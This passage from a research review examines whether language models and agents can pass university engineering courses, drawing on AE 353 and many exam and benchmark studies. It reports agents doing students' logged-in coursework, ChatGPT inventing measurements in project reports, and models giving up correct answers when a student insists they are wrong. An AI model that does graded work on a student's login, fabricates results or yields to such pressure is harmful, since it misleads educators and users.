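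The best evidence on the quality of the work comes from an instructor's account, *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Kästner, 2026). It describes an upper-level course at Carnegie Mellon on building software around machine learning models, usually with 100 to 170 students. In about 2021, GPT-3, an early language model, could already pass the course's reading quizzes without seeing the assigned paper. By 2026, agents could do every assignment. The course is about engineering trade-offs and risks rather than writing code, so its assignments somewhat resemble the design projects in AE 353, but Kästner does not report what marks the agents' work would have earned.

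Course platforms have responded mainly by asking for cooperation. Instructure, which owns Canvas, contacted Google about the "Homework Help" button, and the University of Missouri System had the proctoring company Honorlock stop students from continuing an exam while the button's sidebar was open. The University of Iowa now describes Einstein as decommissioned, but general-purpose browsers can do the same work. Blackboard, which runs another large course platform, complained in *The Latest Front in the Battle for Academic Integrity* that firms were actively marketing such tools to learners.

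Universities can at least forbid students to share their passwords. At the University of Iowa, giving login details to an agent violates the acceptable use policy, partly because the agent can then see classmates' forum posts and the course roster. In October 2025, the Modern Language Association, a body of language and literature scholars, called on lawmakers, educators and platform companies to work together so that institutions could block agents altogether.

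The AI companies have been less willing to help. rawveg's *Six Words and a Login*, a blog post written with AI assistance, summarizes a New York Times investigation from August 2026. The Times reportedly found that the instruction "Log in and complete my quiz" was enough, and that none of the companies whose tools it tested stopped their agents from logging in to course sites. Educators had asked AI companies to make agents identify themselves on these sites, and the companies declined. Perplexity argued that identifying agents "would put the student's privacy and security at risk." But an agent that uses a student's password has access to private information whether or not it identifies itself.

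An agent changes how much effort AE 353 takes, but it can only do the online work, which counts for 50 percent of the grade, and can't sit a paper midterm. A fully online course may not have this barrier. rawveg cites an analysis of federal data in which 26.5 percent of US college and graduate students took all their courses at a distance in fall 2024. Some of those courses have supervised exams, but in the ones that don't, a student could in principle get the grade the agent earns.

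### How often graders notice

Software marks the homework in AE 353 and no person reads it, so a grader who wanted to spot a model's work would have to rely mainly on the three projects.

In the best-known experiment on this question, reported in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted answers written entirely by AI to psychology assessments at the University of Reading in England, without telling the markers. According to Akçapınar's summary, 94 percent of the submissions went undetected, and on average they received higher grades than real students' work.

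If each of three projects independently had a 6 percent chance of being noticed, somebody would notice at least one of them about 17 percent of the time (1 − 0.94³). The true figure for AE 353 could easily be higher, because ChatGPT's fixed template and invented measurements might well make a grader suspicious by the third report. But the Reading result is from an older generation of models, and newer ones may leave fewer such clues.

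More recent evidence suggests that graders can notice AI use across a class more easily than they can prove it against one student. At Brown, 40 of 86 students had perfect scores on a midterm that Serrano had made harder than usual, and dozens gave the same convoluted argument as ChatGPT. This is very strong evidence about the class but weaker evidence about any one student, who could have come up with the argument alone. Serrano sent the evidence to the university, and a committee eventually replied that the incident was "a wake-up call," Gioino reports. By then, Serrano had used the in-person final to settle the grades.

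Detection software has not solved this problem. Akçapınar cites evaluations that found AI-text detectors too inaccurate and unreliable for serious misconduct decisions. American universities are turning away from these detectors, according to Digital Journal's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026).

Akçapınar instead tried to predict which students would behave suspiciously in the Turkish exam, using their activity on the course site in the first eight weeks. The best model identified 14 of the 23 suspicious students and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 29. That might be good enough for offering help early, as Akçapınar recommends, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation.

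Asking students about their work is more promising. Both of Ornik's syllabuses require students to answer the instructor's questions about anything they submit, and the answers can affect the grade. Students in Kästner's course may use AI for every assignment, but afterward they have to discuss the work with a teaching assistant for 15 minutes. Quite a few fail on the first try, but they can repeat the conversation without losing points.

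The penalty in AE 353 could be much larger. Under Bretl's spring 2025 syllabus, a confirmed case of plagiarism may result in a zero on the assignment, and sometimes a failing grade for the course. With Ornik's weights, a student who got a zero on all three projects would have only the 18 points ChatGPT earned on homework, and would need about 84 percent on the exams to pass.

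## Do other engineering courses and newer models give the same result?

Other engineering courses and newer models give only partly the same result. Newer models do much better on exam questions than ChatGPT did in 2023, and in 2025 one of them outscored all 90 students on an engineering exam. But almost all of this evidence comes from exams and collections of questions, and none of it covers design projects like those in AE 353, which accounted for most of the points ChatGPT lost. With the same project marks, ChatGPT would have finished with 89.3, short of an A−, even if it had scored 100 percent on all the homework and exams.

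The date on a paper can also mislead, because papers often appear a year or more after the models they test. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (Gabay, Maoz and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 from the summer of 2024 on old exam questions from Tel Aviv University. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o got 57 percent right and Claude got 62 percent, while random guessing would give about 28 percent. The paper is dated April 2025 and was posted in April 2026, so a reader could easily mistake these for current scores. Ordering results by model release date is safer than ordering them by paper date.

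### Three courses of study in 2023

In spring 2023, students in Yale's introductory computer engineering course could hand in a second version of their work, written with ChatGPT, for a little extra credit, and about 28 percent did. *Analyzing ChatGPT's Aptitude in an Introductory Computer Engineering Course* (Deshpande and Szefer, 2023) reports that these versions averaged between 87 and 100 percent on the weekly quizzes, but 27, 8 and 13 percent on the three homework assignments. Students working without ChatGPT averaged 87 to 91 percent on the same homework.

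The quizzes needed only text. Between 42 and 73 percent of each homework assignment involved a figure, in either the question or the answer, and ChatGPT could neither read nor draw figures at the time. Figures don't explain all the lost marks, because ChatGPT scored only 27 percent on the first assignment, more than half of which was text only. Deshpande and Szefer concluded that ChatGPT could not pass the course, although they had not yet graded the midterm or the practical lab exam.

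An early study of a functional programming course is closer to the Illinois study because it covers every graded item. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Pass An Introductory Level Functional Language Programming Course?*, gave ChatGPT the ten homework assignments, midterm and final of a second-year course with 314 students. Teaching assistants marked its exam answers with the rubric they had used for students. ChatGPT finished with 67 percent, a B−.

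The paper's abstract pairs this 67 percent grade with a rank of 155th out of 314, but ChatGPT reached that rank only with help, such as hints, worked examples and test cases. Without help it ranked 220th. The grade corresponds to the lower rank, because the unassisted marks work out to about 66 percent under the course's weights and the assisted marks to about 80 percent.

ChatGPT scored zero on two problems about Church numerals, which represent numbers as functions. The instructors had swapped two inputs in the usual definition, but ChatGPT used the standard one, apparently because of the familiar name. When the researchers renamed the numerals "Charles numerals," it followed the definition in the question and got most of the marks.

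*Performance of Large Language Models in a Computer Science Degree Program* (Krüger and Gref, 2023) tested models on exams from ten modules of a degree at a German university of applied sciences. The paper reports an average of 79.9 percent for ChatGPT-3.5, although the plain average of the ten scores in its text is 77.9. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 99 percent in Data Science but 29.4 percent in Real-Time Systems, where students calculate whether a computer can finish its tasks on time. Each step uses the result of the previous one, so an early mistake makes the later results wrong. GPT-4 failed the same exam with 33.8 percent.

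Krüger and Gref concluded that neither model could finish the degree, since a high average doesn't make up for a failed module. They left out some tasks with figures and rewrote others as text, which made the test easier for the models. They gave no student marks for comparison.

### Fifty courses at EPFL

The largest study comes from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, collected 5,579 questions in English and French from the exams, assignments and exercise sessions of 50 courses. About 62 percent were multiple choice, and the rest needed a written answer. The courses came from nine programs and included between a third and two thirds of each program's required courses.

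The researchers put the questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using eight prompting strategies:

- Three asked for an answer directly: the bare question, the question after one worked example, and the question addressed to the model as an expert.
- Three had the model write out its reasoning first, either with no examples, with four examples, or by exploring several lines of thought.
- Two had it review its own answer and revise it.

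A student who knows nothing about the subject could take the most common answer from the eight prompts. With this majority vote, GPT-4 got 65.8 percent of questions right and GPT-3.5 got 52.2 percent. GPT-4 scored 55.9 percent when given only the question and 65.1 percent when also asked to reason before answering, so adding that instruction helped almost as much as using all eight prompts.

For 85.1 percent of questions, at least one of GPT-4's eight answers was right. Borges and colleagues treat this as roughly what a student could get with enough knowledge to recognize a correct answer. It is better seen as an upper limit, since the student would have to recognize the correct answer every time. Eight attempts also help a lot on multiple-choice questions, since with four options, eight independent random guesses include the right one about 90 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). The 85.1 percent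 figure is more relevant to homework on sites like PrairieLearn.

Borges and colleagues then counted how many courses GPT-4 would pass by majority vote. For first-year engineering, the results were:

| Pass mark | Share of sampled engineering courses passed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 40% |

These round numbers would fit a sample of just five courses, with four, three and two passes. According to the paper's text, GPT-4 passed at least 83 percent of courses in every program at the lowest pass mark, but the paper's own table shows 80 percent for one program. The researchers also did not weight homework and exam questions as each course does, so a "pass" here is not necessarily a pass in the actual course.

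GPT-4 did worse on harder questions. Instructors rated the difficulty of 376 questions from bachelor's courses, and GPT-4's accuracy was 38 percentage points lower on "very hard" questions than on "very easy" ones, but only 11.5 points lower on "hard" questions than on "easy" ones. Making questions somewhat harder would therefore have done little to stop it from passing, and would have lowered students' marks too. On 197 questions with student results, GPT-4 mostly did well where students did well. The exceptions were mainly long derivations and calculations, some of which GPT-4 got wrong although students averaged between 50 and 90 percent on them.

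GPT-4 also graded the written answers, because the experiment had produced 33,904 of them. It rated each one correct, mostly correct, mostly incorrect or incorrect, worth 1, 0.66, 0.33 or 0 points. To check these ratings, 28 teaching staff from 11 courses graded 3,732 answers without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. GPT-4's grades were about 2.75 percentage points higher than the staff's on average, but the gap for a single course averaged 8.5 points and reached 26. An error that large could push a course over the pass mark, so the overall score of 65.8 percent is more reliable than the pass rates.

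About 57 percent of the course material the EPFL researchers first collected did not qualify for their dataset, which excludes labs, projects, and questions with diagrams, figures or graphs. If we also leave the projects out of AE 353, ChatGPT's average there rises to 89.9, far above GPT-4's 65.8 at EPFL. The Illinois researchers probably used a newer version, and they gave it lecture notes and several attempts. Still, the difference suggests that the structured questions in AE 353 were unusually easy for a model.

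According to EPFL's November 2024 news story *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, the researchers had finished their work a year earlier and expected higher scores if they repeated it.

### Exams taken by reasoning models

Models in 2024 could still make basic mistakes in statics, the study of structures at rest. In *Assessment of ChatGPT for Engineering Statics Analysis*, Hope, Bracey and colleagues (2025) described a six-meter beam to GPT-4o and to o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The beam has supports 2 and 6 meters from its left end. A 40-kilonewton load rests on the overhanging part, centered 1 meter from that end.

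The load tips the beam like a seesaw, so the far support has to hold it down. The 40-kilonewton load acts 1 meter from the near support, and the far support is 4 meters from the near one on the other side, so it must pull down with 40 × 1 / 4 = 10 kilonewtons. The near support must then push up with 50 kilonewtons. GPT-4o gave upward forces of 10 kilonewtons at the near support and 30 at the far one, and o1-preview gave 30 and 10. Both pairs add up to the required 40 kilonewtons, but the beam would rotate under either pair.

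Hope and colleagues then built a custom version of ChatGPT with better instructions, including one to use Python for every calculation. They report that it scored 82 percent on a first-year statics exam, compared with a student average of 75. This took more than minimal effort, because someone who understood statics had to work out which instructions helped.

Reasoning models soon made such help less important. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, the study of an algorithms course at ETH Zurich, GPT-4o failed both take-home exams with 46 and 56 percent. On the same exams, o1-preview passed with 62 and 92 percent. The second exam was easier, and about four in ten students did at least as well on it as o1-preview.

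In April 2025, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025, *Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics*) gave OpenAI's o3 a thermodynamics exam that 90 students at RPTU Kaiserslautern in Germany had taken a few days earlier. The researchers entered the three problems one after another, with a short instruction and no examples, and marked the answers as they had marked the students'. Among the students, 58 percent failed and one got an A. o3 scored above 90 percent in each of three separate runs, higher than any student.

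Contamination is unlikely to explain the result, because the instructors write new problems for each exam and OpenAI had released o3 before the researchers gave it this one. Most of the marks were for analyzing the problem and setting up the right equations, and comparatively few were for the final number. o3 lost a few points on the graphs. The paper's abstract slightly overstates the result when it says o3 solved every problem correctly, since the text describes a major mistake in the third one.

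This was a large improvement in a short time. In late 2024, the same group tested GPT-4o on advanced thermodynamics problems that were easier than the exam and had no graphs, and it scored 55 percent. But the new result comes from one exam in one subject, and the researchers do not say that the marking was blind.

A mathematics study from the same spring had a stronger design. In *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o all eight first-year exams from a British university. They copied its answers out by hand and mixed 40 of these scripts in with the students' papers, and as far as they know, the markers were unaware of this. GPT-4o averaged 71.1, just enough for a first-class mark, while the 128 students who sat all eight exams averaged 69.1. The difference was not statistically significant.

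GPT-4o's average for the year would barely change if somebody repeated the whole test, because good and bad answers to separate questions mostly cancel out. But its marks varied a lot by subject. It scored 86.2 in Multivariable Calculus, where students averaged 63.7, but only 53.8 in Integration, where they averaged 66.8. In Integration it lost marks for assuming results that students normally learn in their third year. Lecture notes might have prevented this, so they could raise marks in some courses by more than the 1 or 2 points they added in AE 353.

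Models also improved on circuits, though the progress is harder to measure. *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving* (2025) cites a score of 48 percent for GPT-4o on 510 undergraduate problems and reports 79.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer Google model, with one attempt per question. The two models were tested on different problems, so some of the gain may come from easier questions.

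### Questions with figures

By 2025 the leading models could read images, but a figure still made a question much harder for them. The best evidence comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026), which tested four models on 433 multiple-choice questions from Iran's 2024 and 2025 national entrance exams for doctoral programs in electrical and computer engineering. Of these questions, 171 depended on a figure. Each model answered every question once in Persian and once in English. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad ran the test in October 2025 and published it 13 months later, in November 2026.

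GPT-5 got 79.9 percent right overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.4, Grok 4 71.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 71.3. The models were about equally good on text, and most of the difference between them came from figures:

| Model | Text only | With a figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 73% | 11 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 72% | 11 points |
| Grok 4 | 82% | 56% | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 54% | 29 points |

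Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad estimate that, after adjusting for field, the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by 0.30 when a question includes a figure. If a model had an 80 percent chance of answering correctly without a figure, or odds of 4 to 1, a figure would lower the odds to 1.2 to 1, or a chance of about 55 percent. Electrical engineering seemed harder than computer engineering for some models only because more of its questions had figures.

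The language made little difference to the totals, but each model answered between 14 and 20 percent of questions correctly in one language and incorrectly in the other. A model's total can therefore stay about the same even when many of its individual answers change. The researchers used a website and left its web search on, so the models may have looked up some of these old exam questions. Only 19 questions were about linear control, the main subject of AE 353.

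A smaller test isolates the effect of a drawing more directly. In *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability*, Culleton and Chang (2026) had ChatGPT write 25 statics questions. ChatGPT-5 answered all 25 correctly as text, but only 17 when the researchers turned the same questions into diagrams, and 15 when they changed the numbers in the diagrams. The drop from 25 to 17 is substantial, but the further drop of two could easily be chance. Because ChatGPT wrote the questions, the perfect score on text is weak evidence of how it would do on an instructor's exam.

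Models struggled with figures in thermodynamics too. Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025), in *From Canonical to Complex*, wrote 50 undergraduate questions that test subtle distinctions, such as whether a process is reversible. The best models of 2025 got 82 percent right, but many models did no better than chance on questions with images. These results are less impressive than o3's exam result in the same subject, perhaps partly because an examiner gives marks for a sound approach, while a question bank usually counts only the answer.

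### Models from 2026

A test from early 2026 shows the difference between an exam mark and a question-bank score even more clearly. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 449 problems that university instructors had used repeatedly in homework and exams. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 59.7 percent, and GPT-5.2 scored 48.8 percent.

These numbers are not comparable with a course grade, though a student with 59.7 percent in AE 353 would fail. The researchers removed easy problems, multiple-choice questions, and picture problems that a model could solve without the picture. A problem counted as solved only if every requested quantity was right. With credit for each correct quantity, Gemini's score would be 66.0. Almost two thirds of the problems were in physics or mathematics, and a smaller share were in electrical and mechanical engineering.

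Gao and colleagues also looked at why the models failed. The models could often do each step of a solution when asked about it on its own, but they lost track of correct intermediate results over a long derivation. Giving a model one correct intermediate answer sometimes helped almost as much as walking it through many of the earlier steps. ChatGPT-3.5 failed Real-Time Systems in much the same way in 2023, though on much easier problems.

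Wawdhane and Das teach a course on quantum computing systems at the University of Texas at Austin. In *Are LLMs Good For Quantum Software, Architecture, and System Design?* (2026), they report giving one of its 90-minute exams to six models. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 83, beating the students by a wide margin, but only after an instructor gave it the research papers relevant to the questions. Without that help it scored 71. Only four students took part, all volunteers, and they had just a calculator and their own notes. Wawdhane and Das also marked the answers themselves.

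The 12-point gain from the research papers is much bigger than ChatGPT's gain from lecture notes in AE 353, probably because the exam covered recent research. All six models did badly on a question about fitting error-correcting codes to quantum hardware with as few resources as possible. This was a small design problem, so their poor results are consistent with ChatGPT's weakness on the AE 353 projects, though one exam question is very little evidence.

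The newest models have done best on a narrower kind of problem. A truss is a frame of straight bars, like the sides of many bridges, in which the load either stretches or squeezes each bar. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 200 truss problems, each with a diagram. GPT-6 Astra solved 97 percent of them, and five other models solved more than 90 percent. An answer counted only if the model got every requested force right and correctly identified which bars were stretched and which were squeezed. Hope and colleagues had found that models from 2024 often confused the two.

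Memorization probably doesn't explain these scores. The researchers wrote 102 of the problems themselves, some by hand, and the typical model did only 1.8 points worse on these than on textbook problems. A diagram of a flat truss also need not be a serious obstacle for the best current models, but this result may not extend to all circuit diagrams or three-dimensional drawings.

Recent models did not all score well. Those released in July 2026 scored between 64.5 and 95.5 percent, so a student's result could depend heavily on which one they used.

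Follow-up prompts could also make answers worse. Apostolakis and colleagues showed each model a correct solution and a message from a student insisting it was wrong. On problems they had already solved, the models rejected the correct solution between 1.6 and 50 percent of the time, depending on the model. In AE 353, follow-up prompts raised ChatGPT's marks, but the researchers knew when a homework answer was wrong. A student who can't tell might talk a model out of a correct answer.

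### Exam marks and course grades

None of these studies gives a model from 2025 or 2026 a grade for a whole course. These are the main results that can be set against students' marks:

| Study | Model | Work covered | Model's score | Comparison with students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | ChatGPT, early 2023 | Whole course | 67% | 220th of 314 |
| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | ChatGPT, fall 2024 | Whole course | 82.24% | Class average 84.99% |
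| *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* | o1-preview | Two take-home exams | 62% and 92% | Ahead of 36% and 58% of students |
| Walker and colleagues | GPT-4o, March 2025 | Eight exams, a full first year | 71.1% | Student average 69.1% |
| Loubet and colleagues | o3, April 2025 | One exam | Above 90% | Ahead of all 90 students |
| Wawdhane and Das | GPT-5.4 Thinking, 2026 | One exam | 71%, or 83% with research papers | Four volunteers |

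Only two rows cover a whole course, and the functional programming course had no design projects. The mathematics exams come closest to a full year of assessment, but they are not engineering. The EPFL study and the Iranian exams cover far more questions than any single course, but they are question banks, so they can't show what grade a model would receive. The MIT committee's broader claim about undergraduate assignments isn't a course grade either.

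A 2026 model would therefore probably do better in AE 353 than ChatGPT did, though this is untested. If it scored 97 percent on all the homework and exams, as GPT-6 Astra did on trusses, and got the same project marks as ChatGPT, it would finish with 87.2. To reach an A−, it would need about 74 percent on the projects, almost 10 points more than ChatGPT got in 2024 but 7 points below the class average.

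## What does a passing grade show about a model's engineering ability?

There is a good case for taking ChatGPT's B at face value. It answered the same questions as the class and received marks on the same scale. Almost everyone would agree that a student with those marks knew a fair amount of control theory, and it seems unfair to hold a program to a different standard.

The B may understate what models could do in fall 2024. Puthumanaillam and colleagues used a free product although more capable models existed, and they did not correct its mistakes. The best model of the time, with better prompts, would presumably have done at least as well. But leaked questions or generous marking could have raised the score. Even without either problem, the marks could overstate the model's engineering ability.

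The grade suggests that ChatGPT would probably have earned a similar mark on another AE 353 exam by the same instructors. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model scoring 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95 percent on another sample from the same source. Most people who hear "a B in control systems" infer much more than a similar mark on a similar exam.

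### What an exam takes for granted

An exam can only sample what a course teaches. For the aircraft whose nose error follows dx/dt = 2x + u, a correction of u = −kx with k = 3 makes the error die away. But if the motor can correct by at most 10 degrees per second, it can't keep up once the error passes 5 degrees, however large k is, because an error of x degrees grows at 2x degrees per second. A student who worked out the first answer could probably work out this one too, so an instructor may not ask for it. Much of what we learn from a person's B is how well they could answer questions like this that weren't on the exam.

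Mancoridis and colleagues explain why this inference usually works for people. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways and tend to do so consistently. For example, the error in dx/dt = ax dies away when a is negative. Some students confuse this with the rule for systems that change in steps, where the error is multiplied by a at each step and dies away when a is between −1 and 1. A student with this confusion will wrongly say that a = −3 is unstable and a = 0.5 is stable, so two questions are enough to expose the mistake.

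Mancoridis and colleagues state this more formally. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept and F the set of interpretations that people hold. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions for which f* is the only member of F that gets every answer right. A person who answers them all correctly must therefore understand the concept. But a model might have an interpretation outside F, so it could get −3 and 0.5 right and then fail on a = −1 for no reason a teacher would recognize. They call this "potemkin understanding," after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

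To look for this, the researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. But with the concepts they had defined correctly, they were wrong about 28 percent of the time when judging whether something was an example, and about 40 percent of the time when producing or editing one. The paper reports the 28 percent as 0.55 because it doubles that error rate so that guessing scores 1.

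A skeptical blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticizes the paper's doubling of error rates and its lack of any comparison with people. The post makes a fair point that students also memorize definitions they can't apply, so reciting a definition is poor evidence of understanding in humans too. It goes too far in also halving the error rates for producing and editing examples, because the paper's table describes only the classification figures as scaled. The post still calls the results some evidence of weak generalization and says people would probably make fewer mistakes.

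The definition test is also less relevant to AE 353 because the course's exams ask students to use concepts, and good marks on them are better evidence of understanding than a correct definition. But when Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter test that required some correct uses as well as the definition, the later answers of models that passed were only modestly more reliable. Their study included no engineering concepts, and all the models they tested are now old.

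Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, ran a related test on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 400 puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The models solved between 63 and 89 percent of them. The researchers then asked for five other uses of the same rule:

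- writing it as a program
- telling valid pairs from invalid ones
- making up a new pair
- repairing a broken pair
- working backward from the second grid to the first

The models managed all five for only 21 to 58 percent of the puzzles.

Part of this drop is expected, because a model with an independent 85 percent chance of success at each of the five tasks would pass them all only 44 percent of the time (0.85⁵). But the models also often contradicted a rule they had just stated correctly, which this calculation doesn't explain. Beger and colleagues did not measure how many people can do all five tasks.

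These studies show that a model can pass the usual test of a skill and fail closely related ones more often than a teacher would expect. They don't show that ChatGPT lacked the ability its B suggested. Nobody has run this kind of test on the content of a control course, although it would be easy to do, for example by following each exam problem with a few questions like the one about the weak motor.

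### Questions the model may have seen before

The grade may also partly reflect contamination, meaning that ChatGPT was trained on the course's questions or similar ones. Standard control problems appear in many textbooks and on many course websites, so ChatGPT had probably seen questions similar to most of those in AE 353. The course's own question bank was several years old, so its questions may have been in the training data too. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report no test for contamination.

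PrairieLearn gives each student a question with different numbers, which protects against a memorized final answer but not against a memorized solution. An auditor who compares scores on original and reworded questions can miss leaked solutions, because the model may do almost as well on the reworded ones. In one experiment in *CleanScore* (2026), a model trained on 100 leaked questions answered all 100 correctly, and 98 of 100 reworded ones.

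If ChatGPT learned a method from textbooks and can apply it to new numbers, it has that skill, just as a student does after practicing on 100 similar problems. But a student sees only a few hundred problems and has to solve unfamiliar ones, whereas a model may have seen a version of nearly every standard problem. Its marks on standard problems are therefore much weaker evidence of how it would do on an unusual one. Prior exposure can't fully explain the results of newer models, though, since o3 outscored every student on a thermodynamics exam with newly written problems.

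Questions can also leak during the test itself, as they did in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023), a much-publicized paper from June 2023 that has since been withdrawn. Its dataset contained 4,550 question parts from 30 MIT courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. The paper reported that GPT-4 achieved a perfect score on a random test set of 288 questions without images.

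GPT-4 reached this score in stages. It first answered each question without help, then graded its own answers from 0 to 5 using the official solutions. It retried any question with less than full marks, this time with the three most similar questions in the collection and their answers as examples. For questions still without full marks, there were further rounds in which GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, criticized its own answer, or answered in the role of various experts. The process ended when every question had full marks.

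This procedure would push the score toward 100 percent even if the model could not solve some of the questions. Suppose the grader gives full marks to 20 percent of wrong answers. A question that the model always gets wrong then has a 67 percent chance of being marked correct within five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵), and an 89 percent chance within ten. The procedure also used the official solution to choose which questions to retry, which a student cannot do in an exam.

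Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, three MIT students, found a worse problem within hours of reading the paper. Some of the examples were so similar to the test question that they gave away the answer. The students compared GPT-4 to a student "fed the answers to a test right before taking it." They also found, according to Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT 4 Can't Get an MIT Degree* (2023), ten questions that nobody could solve from the information given, so a perfect score shows that something is wrong with the test.

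The students then reran the first stage, giving GPT-4 one attempt and no examples, and had graded 96 questions when they posted their results. About 58 percent of the answers were correct, 32 percent were wrong, and the rest were either mostly correct or invalid. The students warned that the grading was unfinished. Still, 58 percent is probably a much better estimate of what GPT-4 could do on these questions by itself than 100 percent is.

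Three MIT professors who co-wrote the paper stated on June 24 that Iddo Drori, its senior author, had posted it without the consent of many co-authors and after hearing about problems that needed fixing. Their statement ended, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." Armando Solar-Lezama, one of the three, said that MIT instructors had not given permission for the use of their course materials, according to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarizes a report in the Chronicle of Higher Education.

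The Illinois study is far better than this. ChatGPT retried homework using feedback that students also get, and neither the follow-up prompts on exams nor the lecture notes revealed the answers.

### What an average leaves out

Even if the exam questions were all new and fairly marked, they could still be a poor measure of what a model can do as an engineer. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models with a team of 29 experts and found this kind of weakness in almost all of them. Only about half of the benchmark papers gave any argument that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Less than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38 percent drew on human exams or other existing material.

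One of their examples, the American mathematics competition AIME, applies directly to engineering courses. The AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will handle awkward numbers. AE 353's paper midterms normally have the same constraint. A problem that a student must finish by hand in a 50-minute exam will have a small matrix and a tidy answer, whereas the drone in the third project has twelve state variables.

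Bean and colleagues also recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately. A course grade combines them, so you can't tell from ChatGPT's B that it was much better at calculation than at design.

Averages can also hide instability, as they did in the Iranian entrance exams. In the grid-puzzle study, GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but it passed only 146 in both. ChatGPT's stable scores in AE 353 are therefore weak evidence that its individual answers were stable, since Puthumanaillam and colleagues don't report how often those answers changed from right to wrong.

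If exams and projects both measure skill in control engineering, the models that do best on the exams should also tend to do best on the projects. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls this convergent validity. The Illinois study tested only one model, and a correlation can't be calculated from one pair of scores. The instructors could calculate one for the students in the class, but a strong correlation among students wouldn't guarantee one among models.

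### Pattern recognition and understanding

Puthumanaillam and colleagues suggest that current assessments "may inadvertently favor pattern recognition over deep understanding." Ornik later said that this contrast was about human learners. But in the paper they also apply it to ChatGPT, writing that its jargon "often masked a lack of fundamental understanding."

They may be right, but their study could not test this because the projects differed from the exams in several other ways. An expert would also have trouble writing the gyroscope report without running the simulator, though an expert should not make up the results.

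Testing the claim requires a definition of understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, defines it as having a mental model that preserves enough of a subject's structure to support prediction, explanation and reasoning about what would happen if things were different. Someone can get a perfect exam score without such a model. The definition is useful here because it suggests questions one could ask in a test.

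If the 2 in the aircraft's equation, dx/dt = 2x + u, becomes a 5, k has to be greater than 5. A solver who has only memorized the pattern can get this right. If a mechanic has instead installed the motor backward, the equation is dx/dt = 2x − u. With u = −kx, it becomes dx/dt = (2 + k)x, so every positive k makes x grow faster, and k must be less than −2. A solver who understands the system will reverse the sign, but one who is matching the pattern will probably still say "greater than 2."

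A researcher could write 50 such pairs, with new numbers in one version and a new structure in the other, and give them to models and students. If the new structure lowered the models' scores much more than the students', that would support the Illinois researchers' view. The closest existing result is from 2023, when ChatGPT ignored a changed definition of Church numerals until the researchers also changed the name. That is decent evidence of pattern matching in an early 2023 model, but little can be inferred from it about the models of 2026.

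The same philosophy paper accepts that people can be reliably competent without a mental model of this kind. That seems right, and it makes the dispute less important in practice. We care whether a colleague understands control theory mainly because knowing this helps us predict how they will handle an unfamiliar problem. If we can give a language model many unfamiliar problems and count its failures, we can predict how it will handle new ones without settling what understanding is.

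### Whether models still struggle with design

Like ChatGPT in AE 353 at Illinois, GPT-3.5 did poorly on projects in the MIT paper. Without the repeated attempts, it solved 73 percent of short exercises, 41 percent of problem-set questions, 36 or 37 percent of exam questions, 26 percent of lab questions and 10 percent of project questions. These numbers are rough because GPT-4 did the grading and there were only 37 project parts.

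Models have since become much better at designing controllers. A review, *When control meets large language models* (2026), now looks cautious in describing them as able to answer textbook-level questions and promising for repetitive work such as tuning a controller, without replacing critical judgment. In *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (2026), models designed controllers for 132 simulated systems. The best model succeeded 94.8 percent of the time and the worst 50.0 percent, so the choice of model matters a lot. *AI Control Scientist* (2026) found a similar spread on its more complex systems, where a large open model passed 74 percent of the tests and a much smaller one 54 percent.

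The most demanding test, *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, November 2026), gave coding agents 44 control tasks on 13 simulated machines, from a pendulum to a humanoid robot. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each had one hour to write a single Python file that turned sensor readings into motor commands without using a neural network. An agent could try its controller from five known starting conditions. The researchers then tested the controller from starting conditions the agent had never seen (40 for the walking robots) and usually required it to succeed from at least 90 percent of them.

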